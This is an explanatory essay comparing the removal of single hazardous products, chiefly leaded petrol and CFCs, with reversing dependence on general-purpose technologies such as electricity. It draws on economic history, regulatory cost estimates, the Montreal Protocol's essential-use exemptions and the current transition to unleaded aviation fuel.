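# Reversing dependence on a general-purpose technology compared with removing a single hazardous product

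## What separates a single product from a general-purpose technology

Governments have removed several harmful products from almost all of their uses. The standard examples are leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. No government has done the same with electricity, computing or fossil energy, which most other production depends on. What users stood to lose in each case determines how far the product bans can serve as precedents for reversing dependence on a general-purpose technology.

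Lead's only job in petrol was to stop knocking, the uncontrolled ignition of fuel inside an engine. In an extract in Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, the energy historian Vaclav Smil describes three ways early carmakers could deal with knocking. They could keep compression low, as Ford did in the Model T of 1908, develop smaller and more efficient engines that ran on better fuel, or put an additive in the petrol. Lead was one such additive, so refiners could remove it and cars kept running. It was a narrow input, meaning a substance that does one job, or a few similar jobs, inside a larger system that can run without it.

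Without electricity, a hospital loses the use of its ventilators, scanners, laboratory analysers, lights and patient records. Its doctors can do roughly what is possible by daylight with hand instruments and drugs that need no refrigeration. In *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey imagine electricity disappearing from a whole economy, with everyone turning to the next best method that current knowledge allows. Semaphore and fast mail could partly replace the telephone, but nothing could replace high-speed computers, the internet or most of the products of biotechnology. They suggest that the number of technologies lost is a rough measure of how general electricity has become.

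### Three marks and a disputed boundary

The term "general-purpose technology" comes from the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, whose paper first circulated in 1992 and appeared in a journal in 1995. They defined such a technology by three features: most sectors use it, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it. *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?* (Vannuccini and Prytkova, 2021) describes how these features reinforce one another. Producers improve the technology because many industries buy it, each improvement gives those industries more reason to invent things around it, and the inventions enlarge the market. The reverse can also happen, with producers and user industries each holding back because the other does.

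A general-purpose technology differs from a widely sold product mainly because other inventions and ways of working are built around it. In a steam-powered factory, a central shaft drove the machines, and those that needed the most power had to stand close to it. Once each machine had its own electric motor, managers could arrange the floor in the order of the work, which helped lead to Ford's assembly line. Removing the motors now would take away the factory's source of power and also disrupt its layout and the organisation of its work, which depend on them.

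Economists disagree about where the category ends. Bekar and colleagues list six characteristics instead of three, and the most relevant to reversal is the absence of close substitutes. In most of the technology's applications, no other combination of technologies can do the job, and the whole application fails without it. The economic historian Alexander Field had questioned whether the category is important. He argued that the cotton gin had a single purpose but arguably large effects, while the felt-tipped pen is general in purpose but changed little. Bekar and colleagues reply that the pen fails their test because it has many close substitutes. They include technologies with one generic use, such as railways and the printing press, if that use extends across most of the economy. They also concede that the difference between the category and other technologies is "a matter of degree".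 The electronic computer clearly entered the category between 1950 and 1990, but nobody can identify the exact year.

Some scholars recognise only two or three general-purpose technologies since the industrial revolution, and Vannuccini and Prytkova doubt that artificial intelligence fits the definition. Other lists are much looser. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) includes the factory system and the discipline of chemical engineering, and other researchers have nominated carbon nanotubes and 3D printing. The choice of list matters when looking for precedents, because societies have certainly given up at least one technology on the looser lists. Bekar and colleagues include the three-masted sailing ship, which has almost completely disappeared, although sea trade has continued.

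### Four things called reversal

People use "reversal" for at least four different events. The sailing ship is an example of only one of them, replacement, in which a newer technology does the same job as the old one and users keep the service, often in a better form.

Removing a technology from some uses leaves it in use for others. *Technologies in Decline* (Koretsky, van Lente and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of the insecticide DDT, which is still used against disease-carrying insects, and incandescent bulbs, which are still used for special purposes. A ban may therefore cut total use steeply while the remaining users depend on the product as much as before.

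Halting further development of a technology stops it from improving but does not affect existing use. *Social Control of Technological Risks* discusses one such halt, the moratorium on US funding for experiments that make dangerous viruses more transmissible. No industry yet relied on that research. A similar halt on a technology already in wide use would not reduce dependence, which could keep growing as more people adopted the existing version.

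Users can also give up a technology altogether and either return to an older way of getting the service or do without it. People usually mean this when they ask whether a society could turn back from something, and it is much harder to find in the historical record than replacement.

In the strict sense, a reversal is a lasting fall in the use of a technology that people have already widely adopted. Slower growth, a smaller share of a growing total, and a halt to development do not count. Replacement does count, though it is weak evidence that anyone could manage without the service. The fall must be lasting because declines can reverse. Koretsky and colleagues point to European coal mines that reopened because of the war in Ukraine.

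Their book also sorts declines by scale, from a single substance to an entire system, and by whether they are deliberate. The CFC ban was deliberate and targeted a class of substances. Deliberately ending a whole system is a different task, and scholars know less about it than one might expect because research on technology has concentrated on how new technologies emerge.

### Many users, few producers

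A technology can have many uses but few suppliers. CFCs cooled refrigerators, propelled sprays and helped to make foams, yet a fairly small number of chemical companies produced them. In such cases regulators can focus on the producers, who are easier to find, inspect and bargain with than millions of refrigerator owners.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the safety record of civil nuclear power and aviation partly to concentration, since the sources of risk lie in a limited number of facilities run by technically competent organisations. Control is harder when an innovation creates a general capability that people can use for many purposes, as smartphones and methods of genetic manipulation do. The harm then depends on what each user does, so enforcement has to be directed at the users.

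Concentrated supply makes it easier for a government to order the withdrawal of a technology, but the loss is just as hard on the people who depend on it. In many countries, most electricity comes from a limited number of large power stations. If a government shut them down, a hospital that relied on them would still lose its supply.

Large, concentrated producers can also be difficult to change. An inspector can easily visit a big plant, but replacing it may take decades. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, reviews the work of David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology who studied nuclear power, high-rise building and large irrigation schemes, among other cases. He found that long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and reliance on specialised infrastructure all made mistakes slow and expensive to correct.

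### Why correction comes late

Collingridge described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily, but they do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

Collingridge's own example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 its design and use were still easy to change, but nobody could have predicted its effects on the air or on social life. By the time those effects were obvious, the car was very hard to change. Collingridge attributed this to entrenchment: technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. His list of harms that nobody could have foreseen in 1908 also includes lead in petrol, which is a slightly odd fit because authorities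 did eventually remove it, without having to undo roads or suburbs. Far less had grown up around the additive than around the car, so the dilemma applies to both but much more strongly to the car.

Collingridge advised favoring technologies whose mistakes are quick to discover and cheap to correct, and keeping alternatives available. Croy objects that these precautions cost money and that nobody can estimate how much at the start. If air pollution from cars was unforeseeable in 1908, so was the cost of monitoring it. He thinks that knowledge grows gradually, and that with most technologies people are neither completely ignorant of the effects nor completely unable to make changes.

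Later experience mostly supports Croy. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, which reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation, treats the tension as real but less disabling than its strongest versions imply. New technologies often do harm in familiar ways, such as through combustion fumes, that regulators already know how to deal with. The slowest and most contentious cases involved harms whose mechanism scientists had only just discovered, such as CFC damage to the ozone layer. Governments still removed CFCs, even though they were already in wide use when the harm was discovered, which suggests that late discovery does not by itself prevent removal.

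### Lock-in

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) shows how an economy can settle on an inferior technology and then have trouble leaving it. The cause is increasing returns to adoption. A technology becomes more attractive to the next user as more people use it, because producers learn from experience or users gain from matching one another. The earlier *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) gives the example of an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may choose either side of the road. When one side happens to get far enough ahead, everyone joins it, and small inducements to individual drivers will not get them to switch back.

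Puffert's *Path Dependence* reproduces a numerical example from Arthur in which the payoff from each technology depends on how many people have already chosen it.

| Earlier adopters of the same technology | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from technology A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 19 |
| Payoff from technology B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 19 | 31 |

The first adopter chooses A because its payoff is 10 and B's is 4. Everyone after that also chooses A, because B never gains the adoptions that would raise its payoff. After ninety adoptions, A's payoff is 19, but B's would have been 31 with the same number of adoptions.

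The same figures show that changing course costs more later. At the outset, a government could have steered people to B by paying the first twenty adopters the difference in payoff between A and B, at a total cost of about 63 units (if payoffs rise evenly between the columns). Once ninety people have chosen A, it would have to pay the next fifty, at a cost of about 380. This illustrates Collingridge's dilemma, because intervention costs least at the outset, when nobody yet knows the payoffs.

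The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think such traps are rare in practice because anyone who owned B and could see its promise would sell it below cost at first and recover the money later. Puffert replies that the disputed cases typically involve imperfect foresight, which is common with untested products. His reply seems fair for young technologies but weaker for old ones, whose merits people have had decades to compare.

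Lock-in can keep people using a technology even when a rival would have served them better from the start. But people can also depend heavily on a technology that never had a better rival. A hospital, for example, relies on electricity because nothing else can do the same job, and it would probably have come to rely on electricity even if history had gone differently.

### The parts of dependence

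Dependence on a technology is what users would still lose if it became unavailable and they adapted as well as they could within a stated time. The time matters because the loss varies greatly with it. In an hour, the hospital has only its batteries and whatever the staff can improvise, whereas in thirty years architects could design a different hospital.

Four parts of dependence can be measured. Breadth of use is the range of activities that need the technology. The performance gap is the extra cost or lost quality from switching to the best available substitute. Equipment life determines how soon users can switch without scrapping working machines, buildings and networks. Skill loss is the decline in people's ability to do a task without the technology, either through disuse or because newcomers never learn how.

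A technology that scores high on one part may score low on another. Incandescent bulbs hung in almost every home, but a householder could replace one in a minute with a newer type that fitted the same socket. Waiting for equipment to wear out may not end the dependence. Puffert notes that none of the original equipment built to the standard railway gauge is still running, but the gauge survives because track and wheels wear out at different times and each replacement has to fit what is already there. The parts can also make one another worse. When the last people who know an older method retire, the best available substitute deteriorates, and the performance gap between it and the technology widens even though the technology has not changed.

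## How leaded petrol and CFCs were removed

Cars almost everywhere once burned leaded petrol, and most American households owned something that contained CFCs, but people lost little when governments withdrew both products. Refiners added lead to petrol because it was the cheapest option, and the alternatives cost only slightly more. Ethyl Corporation, which sold the lead additive tetraethyl lead (TEL), acknowledged that refiners used it for economic reasons, although the company's 1960s paper *Evaluation of Use vs. Non-Use of TEL in Gasoline* called lead "an essential ingredient in gasoline".

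### Replacing the octane

Refiners added lead to petrol to raise its octane rating, a measure of how well a fuel resists knocking. Newell and Rogers (2003), in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*, note that lead, unlike the sulphur in coal, does not occur naturally in petroleum. Refiners could therefore remove it by adding less, but they had to make up the octane. They could process the petrol further, chiefly by reforming and isomerisation, which rearrange its molecules into forms that knock less, or blend in different additives, such as alcohols or MTBE (methyl tertiary-butyl ether). In the final phase-down, isomerisation replaced around 40 percent of the lost octane, additives about a third, and other refinery processes most of the rest.

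The catalytic converter created the first large market for unleaded petrol. Converters clean exhaust gases, but lead destroys them. Carmakers in the United States fitted them to new cars from the 1975 model year. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required those cars to use unleaded petrol and to have fuel inlets that only an unleaded nozzle would fit, and it required filling stations to stock the fuel. As Americans scrapped older cars, demand for leaded petrol shrank. Oil & Gas Journal's *U.S. Refiners Scramble to Meet Reformulated Gasoline Mandate* (1992) put unleaded petrol at 27.5 percent of the US market in 1977 and about 96 percent in 1991.

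EPA also limited how much lead refiners could use. It issued its first limits in 1973 but postponed them until 1979.

| From | Grams of lead per US gallon | Averaged over |
|---|---|---|
| October 1979 | 0.8 (large refiners) | All petrol |
| October 1980 | 0.5 (large refiners) | All petrol |
| Late 1982 | 1.10 | Leaded petrol only |
| July 1985 | 0.50 | Leaded petrol only |
| January 1986 | 0.10 | Leaded petrol only |
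| 1996 | Ban on lead in road fuel | – |

The 1982 limit was stricter in practice than the one before it, although it looks looser. The older rule let refiners put more lead into each leaded gallon if they sold more unleaded petrol.

According to Newell and Rogers, limits on refiners account for only about 36 percent of the fall in lead use between 1979 and 1988, and the replacement of old cars accounts for most of the rest. The limits mainly made the decline happen sooner. By 1981, lead use had fallen to a level that new cars alone would not have achieved until about 1987.

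### The cost per gallon

In *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*, Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues (1985) estimated for EPA the cost of cutting the lead limit from 1.10 to 0.10 grams per gallon of leaded petrol. They ran a model of the American refining industry, with about 350 equations, under the old and new limits with the same demand for fuel, and took the difference in cost. The estimated cost was $608 million in 1986, falling to $441 million in 1992 (in 1983 dollars). Americans bought about 100 billion gallons of petrol a year, so the 1986 figure comes to roughly 0.6 cents a gallon.

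The cost was low partly because refiners had unused capacity. In the model, they met the new limit in 1986 by running their reforming units at 67 percent of capacity instead of 50 percent, without building anything new.

The Lead Industries Association, a trade group, hired a consultancy to make its own estimate of the cost for 1988. The consultancy's figure was $995 million, about twice what EPA was then forecasting for that year. Schwartz and colleagues got $1,016 million when they put the consultancy's assumptions into their own model, so the disagreement was about the assumptions, which included a 27 percent real annual charge for capital. Even the industry's figure comes to about one cent per gallon of petrol sold.

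Drivers also stood to save money, since lead corroded exhaust systems and fouled spark plugs. Schwartz and colleagues expected lower maintenance bills to save about $914 million in 1986, more than the rule would cost refiners. By that estimate the performance gap was negative, even without counting the 172,000 children whom the rule would keep below the official threshold for harmful blood lead that year.

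Unleaded petrol cost less than two cents a gallon more to make than leaded, but filling stations charged about seven cents more for it, apparently as a marketing strategy. In a 1983 survey, EPA found leaded fuel in about 15.5 percent of the vehicles that needed unleaded. This "misfuelling" ruined their catalytic converters and slowed the decline in lead. When EPA (1985) announced the new limits, it expected lead use in 1988 to be 67 percent higher than it had forecast three years earlier.

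EPA stopped at 0.10 grams because some older engines seemed to need a little lead to protect their valve seats, the surfaces the valves close against. *Air Pollution* (1986), by the congressional audit office GAO, reports that EPA concluded 0.04 to 0.07 grams would be enough. Even that may have been too cautious, since the US Army had switched many kinds of vehicles and generators to unleaded fuel in the 1970s and found no detectable increase in valve problems. The remaining burden fell unevenly, as Argonne National Laboratory's *Effects on minority and low-income households of the EPA proposal* found that low-income households with cars were more likely than average to own ones that needed leaded petrol.

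### Trading lead credits

Large refiners often had the equipment to make high-octane petrol with little lead, but many small refiners did not. From late 1982, EPA let a refiner that used less lead than its limit sell the difference as credits to one that used more, as long as their combined average met the limit. In 1985, EPA also let refiners save unused credits for the next two years. Schwartz and colleagues give the example of a refinery that makes five million gallons at 0.90 grams of lead per gallon when the limit is 1.10. It can sell the spare million grams or use them later to make ten million gallons at 0.20 grams per gallon instead of 0.10.

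Refiners used the scheme heavily. Newell and Rogers report that traded credits rose from about 7 percent of all lead in use in the third quarter of 1983 to more than half in the second quarter of 1987. They estimate that trading and saving credits together cut costs by hundreds of millions of dollars, although the EPA never collected full data on prices.

The scheme also had a political effect. President Reagan's administration had promised businesses relief from regulation and considered loosening the lead limits. According to *Leading the Charge*, a history of the trading programme, refiners that had already invested in unleaded capacity decided they had more to gain from equal treatment than from deregulation. Small refiners that could not afford new equipment could now buy credits. The scheme offered no such help to the makers of the additive. The Environmental Defense Fund (2011), a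 campaign group, counts three attempts by companies that profited from lead to undo the phase-down, in 1978, 1982 and 1985. By 1985, most refiners accepted the case for removing lead.

The process took far longer worldwide. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) counts 117 countries that still used leaded petrol in 2002. A campaign that began that year offered technical help and investment in refineries, but local oil dealers and lead producers resisted it. Road use ended in July 2021, when Algeria became the last country to stop, though some small aircraft still burned leaded fuel. Removing this single additive from road fuel took more than 45 years from the arrival of America's first cars with catalytic converters, even though refiners knew how to replace it throughout that time.

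### CFCs, job by job

CFCs had several unrelated uses. Before international controls, refrigerants made up 45 percent of American use, gases for blowing foam 30 percent, cleaning agents and other uses 20 percent, and aerosol propellants 5 percent, according to an industry breakdown reproduced in *The High Cost of Cool* (Lieberman, 1994).

In 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer that at first required CFC production to fall by half. Governments later changed this to a full phase-out, by the end of 1995 in developed countries and 2010 in developing ones. They allowed exemptions for essential uses, the best known being asthma inhalers. The treaty restricted new production, so owners could keep running existing machines as long as they could find CFCs to refill them.

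Propellants were the easiest CFCs to replace. The National Academies' *Policy Implications of Greenhouse Warming* (1992) put the price of hydrocarbon propellants at $0.65 a kilogram, against $2.25 for CFCs. Hydrocarbons are flammable, so manufacturers would have to spend about $100,000 making each filling line safe, but after that they would save money on almost every can.

Foam makers turned to hydrocarbons, water and HCFCs, related gases that do less damage to the ozone layer. In the United States, the makers of foam cartons and food packaging announced in 1988 that they would stop using CFCs, which were then in about a third of foam food-service products. EPA's *Benefits of the CFC Phaseout* describes this as the first time an industry gave up CFCs voluntarily.

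Many firms that used CFCs for cleaning found that they could do without them, and some found that they could skip the cleaning altogether. Electronics manufacturers had used CFC solvents to wash circuit boards after soldering. Some switched to water-based cleaners, while others adopted soldering methods that made washing unnecessary. The telephone company AT&T set itself a deadline of the end of 1994 to stop using CFC solvents and met it in 1993. A military centre that repaired missile guidance systems, whose parts had to fit to within a few thousandths of a millimetre, gave up nearly all of the more than two million pounds of CFC solvents it had been using each year.

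Refrigeration was harder because the fluid has to boil and condense at the right temperatures without being too flammable or toxic. The leading candidate, HFC-134a, does not harm ozone but is a strong greenhouse gas. Only laboratories were making it when governments signed the protocol. Seidel, Ye and Andersen recount in *Technological Change in the Production Sector Under the Montreal Protocol* that in 1988 an expert panel expected new compounds to take five to ten years to reach the market, and thought the main obstacle was the lack of worldwide controls on CFCs. The chemical companies ICI and DuPont opened the first commercial plants for HFC-134a in 1990. By 1994, carmakers were fitting air conditioners designed for it in most new models.

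### The 85 percent claim

Seidel and colleagues state that methods other than new fluorocarbons (HCFCs and HFCs, close chemical relatives of CFCs) replaced "up to 85 percent" of the substances that damage ozone. These methods include hydrocarbons, water-based cleaning, recycling and leak repair.

The 85 percent figure comes from two earlier estimates. Mack McFarland found that HCFCs and HFCs had replaced only about 20 percent of CFCs between 1986 and 1997. A 2014 report by the policy institute Chatham House put the fluorocarbon share at 15 percent for ozone-depleting substances in general. So 85 percent is the higher of the two results, and 80 percent would be just as defensible for CFCs. Stephen Andersen co-wrote both the Chatham House report and the paper that relies on it, so the second estimate is less independent than it looks.

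McFarland measured replacement against the amount of CFCs that people would have used if nothing had changed. If he assumed that use would have grown quickly, the avoided use looks large. The percentage is also based on weight, regardless of purpose, so a kilogram of solvent that a factory stopped wasting counts as much as a kilogram of refrigerant replaced in a hospital's cooling system, often with another fluorocarbon.

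The broad finding is still believable because it fits what happened in cleaning, foam and aerosols. A forecaster who looked only for a new chemical to replace CFCs would have missed most of the eventual substitutes.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Before HFC-134a went on sale, DuPont and EPA expected it to cost three to five times as much as CFCs, and ICI expected six to eight times. Seidel and colleagues call these fears unwarranted, because by 2015 the price was about $7 a kilogram, slightly more than double the 1980s price of CFCs after adjusting for inflation. But the forecasts were roughly right for the first few years. In 1994, Lieberman found HFC-134a selling for at least $7 a pound, when common CFC refrigerants had cost less than $1 a pound before the phase-out.

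The National Academies estimated the cost of the whole phase-out at about $2.0 billion a year in the United States and $6.3 billion worldwide (in 1990 dollars). They estimated the cost of each use separately. Each car air conditioner, for example, would cost an extra $50 when it was replaced, and each domestic refrigerator an extra $60. They assumed that HCFCs would cost twice as much as CFCs and HFCs three times as much. They left out taxes and the value of equipment that owners would have to scrap early.

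Lieberman, who worked for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, put the cost at $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over ten years, or about $4.5 billion to $9.9 billion a year, for American refrigeration and air conditioning alone. Much of the difference from the National Academies' estimate comes from cars. Lieberman counted the cost of keeping old air conditioners running, while the National Academies counted the cost of fitting new ones when the old ones wore out. He assumed that 140 million vehicles would each need two more services, each costing $100 to $150 more than before, or $28 billion to $42 billion in total. Part of that increase was a federal tax on CFCs of $4.35 a pound, which drivers paid and the government received as revenue.

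Lieberman's other large item was electricity, which he put at between zero and $32.1 billion. EPA later reported that by 2000 owners had converted or replaced 45 percent of chillers, the large machines that cool big buildings, and were saving $480 million a year on energy. This does not quite refute Lieberman, because he had argued that new machines would use less energy than old ones for reasons that had little to do with the refrigerant, and that they should be compared with equally modern machines using CFCs. Manufacturers had stopped developing such machines, so nobody can test the top of his range.

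Nobody seems to have added up the total cost afterwards, so there is no way to tell which forecast was closer. The size of the forecasts matters more to the question of dependence. Lieberman's highest estimate comes to $994 per household over the decade, or about $99 a year. A household would notice that cost, but it would lose far more by giving up its refrigerator.

### Why removal worked

Lead and CFCs each served a narrow purpose in the machines that used them, so they could be removed without giving up the machines. A domestic refrigerator that sold for $500 to $1,500, for example, held roughly one kilogram of CFCs, worth about $2.25 at the National Academies' price. Manufacturers had to redesign parts of the refrigerator, but kitchens, supermarkets and the farms that supplied them did not have to change.

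The lead campaign can teach only a limited amount about larger changes. *As World Celebrates End of Leaded Petrol* (Cullinan, 2021) reports that UNEP saw lessons in it for phasing out fossil fuels. Some may carry over, such as how to help poorer countries pay for new equipment. But when Algeria stopped selling leaded petrol, its drivers switched to unleaded, which a fossil fuel phase-out would also remove.

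Governments also had few producers to deal with. Schwartz and colleagues considered whether EPA could solve the misfuelling problem by policing drivers instead. Nearly 100 million vehicles required unleaded petrol, and more than 100,000 filling stations sold fuel. Extending annual inspections to all the vehicles would have cost about $650 million a year, more than removing the lead, and would still have missed many offenders. But the country had only about 250 refineries, and EPA could check their reports against the sales records of the companies that supplied the lead.

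The credit scheme accidentally showed how much this helped. Large service stations discovered they could earn credits by adding alcohol to leaded petrol, which lowered its average lead content. By the start of 1985, 300 of these blenders were reporting trades to the EPA, and within a year the number had doubled. Their reports were full of errors, and enforcement slowed.

Factories in 22 countries made CFCs in 1986, but the larger plants in developed countries accounted for roughly 95 percent of output. The remaining producers were few enough that richer countries could pay them to stop. The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund approved $275 million to end CFC production in five developing countries, most of it for China and India.

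The switch was also easier because many producers had substitutes to sell. DuPont and ICI could supply their CFC customers with HFC-134a, and refiners could sell unleaded petrol to the same drivers. DuPont, the largest CFC maker, offered to stop a year early, but EPA, fearing shortages, persuaded it to continue. Additive makers such as Ethyl had much less to gain from the switch, which may be why they resisted for so long.

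Finally, users had a substitute or soon got one. Refiners already knew how to make high-octane petrol without lead. The new refrigerant, HFC-134a, arrived after the 1987 protocol, but DuPont had applied in 1980 for a patent on a way of making it. The treaty gave companies a reason to finish testing a known compound and build factories for it. The case is therefore much weaker evidence for banning something that nobody yet knows how to replace.

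### How pervasive CFCs were

One objection to treating CFCs as a narrow input is that they were used nearly everywhere. Lieberman wrote that they affected "the life of nearly every American", and his figures support this. Americans owned about 140 million vehicles with CFC air conditioners and 150 million refrigerators, most of which used CFCs. At least 80,000 chillers, most of them using CFCs, cooled large buildings, and more than a million shops, restaurants and other establishments used CFCs to keep food or goods cold. He also counted hundreds of other uses for CFCs and related compounds in agriculture, manufacturing, medicine and fire suppression.

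The objection is partly right, because a product can be present throughout an economy and still be removable. The number of places where people use a product is therefore a poor guide to how much they depend on it. The hundreds of uses of CFCs involved only a few physical tasks, such as carrying heat, making bubbles in plastic and dissolving grease, and engineers could work on each of these separately. A circuit-board factory could change its soldering without waiting for a new refrigerant, and a manufacturer that had redesigned one model of refrigerator could sell it to millions of households.

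Refrigeration is closer to a general-purpose technology than the refrigerant gas is. By Lieberman's figures, cooling of all kinds used about 28 percent of America's electricity, and people had built supermarkets, restaurants and office towers on the assumption that it would be available. If governments had banned artificial cooling, a food company would have had to change what it sold, how far it shipped its products and how often its customers shopped, rather than just order a different refrigerant.

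## Essential-use exemptions and the uses that outlast a ban

When developed countries stopped making CFCs for general use at the start of 1996, drug companies still needed them as propellants in asthma inhalers. The parties to the Montreal Protocol had prepared for such cases in 1992 by adopting Decision IV/25, which allows a country to keep producing or importing a banned substance for a use that the parties accept as essential. Regulators have since borrowed the test for other chemicals that some people still need.

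### Four conditions

An exemption must meet all four conditions of the essential-use test, which is reproduced in UNEP's *Handbook on Essential Use Nominations* (2005). One is that the use must be necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, which includes "cultural and intellectual aspects". Read generously, this condition might cover a film archive as well as a hospital.

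There must also be no alternative that is technically and economically feasible and acceptable for health and the environment. This condition is much harder to meet. Keeping food and vaccines cold is important to health, but refrigerators could run on other fluids. A use that qualifies now will stop qualifying once a good substitute goes on sale.

More of a substance can be made for an essential use only if users have taken every economically feasible step to reduce the amount they need and the amount that escapes, and if existing stocks, including recycled material, are too small or too poor in quality to meet the need. According to EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2007), the United States never received an exemption for halons, gases that put out fires, partly because enough was already in storage. Russia received one for 352 tonnes in 1996, but its halon exemptions ended after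 2000.

### From application to tonnage

A company that wants an exemption applies to its own government, which decides whether to nominate the use. Nominations are due by 31 January. The treaty's secretariat passes each one to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, a body of outside experts. One of the panel's committees checks it against the conditions for an exemption, and the panel reports by 30 April. A working group of governments then discusses the report, and the parties decide at their annual meeting. If they approve, the country may produce or import a specified quantity of the substance for a specified period. The company still has to find a manufacturer willing to supply the substance.

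The American exemption for 2007 shows how closely regulators could examine small quantities. The government submitted its nomination in January 2005, and the parties authorised up to 1,000 tonnes of CFCs. The Food and Drug Administration then worked out how much the inhaler makers would need. In November 2006, EPA proposed to allow 125.3 tonnes. After receiving comments from twelve organisations, it raised the allowance to 167.0 tonnes, adding 22.4 tonnes for one company's epinephrine inhalers and 19.3 tonnes for three products made by another. The rule took effect on 12 June 2007, almost halfway through the year it covered.

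One commenter said that each cut in the exemption allowance made production of the two main CFCs for inhalers less efficient and more expensive, because the only plant still making them had the capacity for far larger volumes. Another commenter opposed all exemptions, arguing that they discourage companies from developing alternatives.

### Asthma inhalers

Most of the exempted CFCs went into metered-dose inhalers, small pressurised cans that release a measured puff of medicine. The European Commission's *Strategy for the phaseout of CFCs in metered dose inhalers* (1998) estimated that manufacturers used about 10,000 tonnes of CFCs a year to make some 500 million inhalers, or about 20 grams each. At least 25 million people in Europe had asthma, and it probably killed 16,000 of them a year, so inhalers easily met the health requirement for an exemption.

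It was less clear whether patients had a substitute for pressurised inhalers. Dry powder inhalers need no propellant, and almost every asthma drug was available in that form. They accounted for up to 85 percent of inhaler use in some countries, especially in Scandinavia and the Netherlands, but about 80 percent of inhalers prescribed across Europe were still pressurised. In some countries dry powder inhalers cost considerably more than the cheapest pressurised inhalers, and some very young children had difficulty using them. The exemption protected patients who had no alternative, but it probably also preserved low prices and existing prescribing habits.

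The other substitute was a pressurised inhaler with an HFC propellant. It was hard to develop because changing the gas meant reformulating the medicine. In the old inhalers, one CFC pushed the drug out of the can and another dissolved or suspended it. The particles had to be the right size to reach the airways, and chemists struggled to reproduce that size without CFCs. Health authorities then had to check that each new product was safe and effective, and every EU country ran its own review.

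The work also had to be repeated drug by drug. Fast-acting relievers and inhaled steroids made up about 80 percent of Europe's CFC inhalers, and the most widely prescribed of these came in several brands, but some other types of medicine had only one or two products. The Commission did not want to withdraw CFCs from any type of medicine until patients had enough acceptable alternatives.

UNEP's *Summary by year of essential use exemptions* gives the total that the parties authorised for each year.

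| Year | 1996 | 1998 | 2000 | 2002 | 2004 | 2006 | 2009 | 2010 | 2012 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs authorised (tonnes) | 13,870 | 11,989 | 8,367 | 7,134 | 7,720 | 2,039 | 682 | 2,488 | 908 | 258 | 0 |

These figures are upper limits, and actual production could be much lower, as it was in the United States in 2007. The steepest fall came after 2004. In 2003, the parties had decided that developed countries would soon get no more CFCs for inhalers unless they submitted a plan with an end date for CFC inhalers containing only salbutamol, a common reliever. The European Commission had expected Europe to need no CFC inhalers by 2003, but the EU still held an authorisation for 22 tonnes of CFCs in 2009. Exports may explain part of the delay, since a quarter of European-made inhalers went abroad.

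The jump in 2010 came from a change in who had to apply rather than a relapse. The treaty had let developing countries produce CFCs until that year, so their inhaler makers had not needed exemptions. The country figures in UNEP's *Essential-use exemptions approved by the Meetings of the Parties* show nine developing countries entering the process in 2010 with a combined 2,064 tonnes, including 972 for China and 344 for India. The combined total for Russia, the United States and the EU fell from 682 tonnes to 424.

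Five of the nine countries, including India and Egypt, held exemptions for only that one year. The last authorisations, for 2015, were 183 tonnes for China and 75 tonnes for Russia, whose exemption by then covered its aerospace industry. The inhaler exemption lasted twenty years beyond the ban in developed countries, even though the technical problem was well defined and large companies were working on it from the start.

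### Leaded aviation fuel

Small aircraft with piston engines still burn leaded petrol half a century after unleaded fuel for cars became widely available. Aircraft engines run at high power, especially during take-off, and many have high compression or turbochargers, which make knocking more likely. Knocking can damage an engine, which is more serious in the air than on the road. The standard fuel, 100LL ("100-octane low lead"), suits every piston aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Transition Plan to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026) reports that about 175,000 piston aircraft are actively flying in the United States, and that they burned an estimated 180 million gallons of 100LL in 2023.

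The National Academies' *Understanding the Transition to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026) reports that more than 70 percent of the American fleet could use UL94, a lower-octane unleaded fuel already on sale. Yet most of those aircraft still use leaded 100LL, because a minority of engines need its higher octane and few airports want to pay for a second set of tanks and pumps. Airports therefore tend to stock the one fuel that the whole fleet can use. UL94 also cost an average of $0.68 a gallon more than 100LL at airports that sold both in July 2024.

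Three companies or partnerships have developed unleaded fuels meant to replace 100LL in all aircraft:

| Fuel | Developer | Position in summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| G100UL | General Aviation Modifications, Inc. (GAMI) | Approved for nearly all certified piston aircraft; owners must buy approval documents |
| 100R | Swift Fuels | Approved for about 1,200 engine models and 1,600 airframe models |
| UL100E | LyondellBasell and VP Racing Fuels | Still in testing, with no fleet authorisation |

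GAMI received its broad approval in 2022, but pilots have been slow to trust the fuel. Inside Climate News' *The Clock Is Ticking on Leaded Aviation Fuel* describes a pilot presenting photographs that he said showed fuel leaks and damaged paint. GAMI's head of engineering replied that about 150 aircraft in California had been using the fuel and eleven had reported leaks. Ten of those had blue stains, suggesting that they had already been leaking 100LL, which is dyed blue. GAMI has an interest in this explanation, but it says the FAA has not identified a safety problem specific to the fuel either.

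The new fuels may not be safe to mix. GAMI considers its fuel compatible with Swift's, but Swift advises against combining them. A pilot who filled up at one airport might be unable to top up safely at the next. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association expects the industry will have to choose a single fuel, while the FAA intends to let the market decide.

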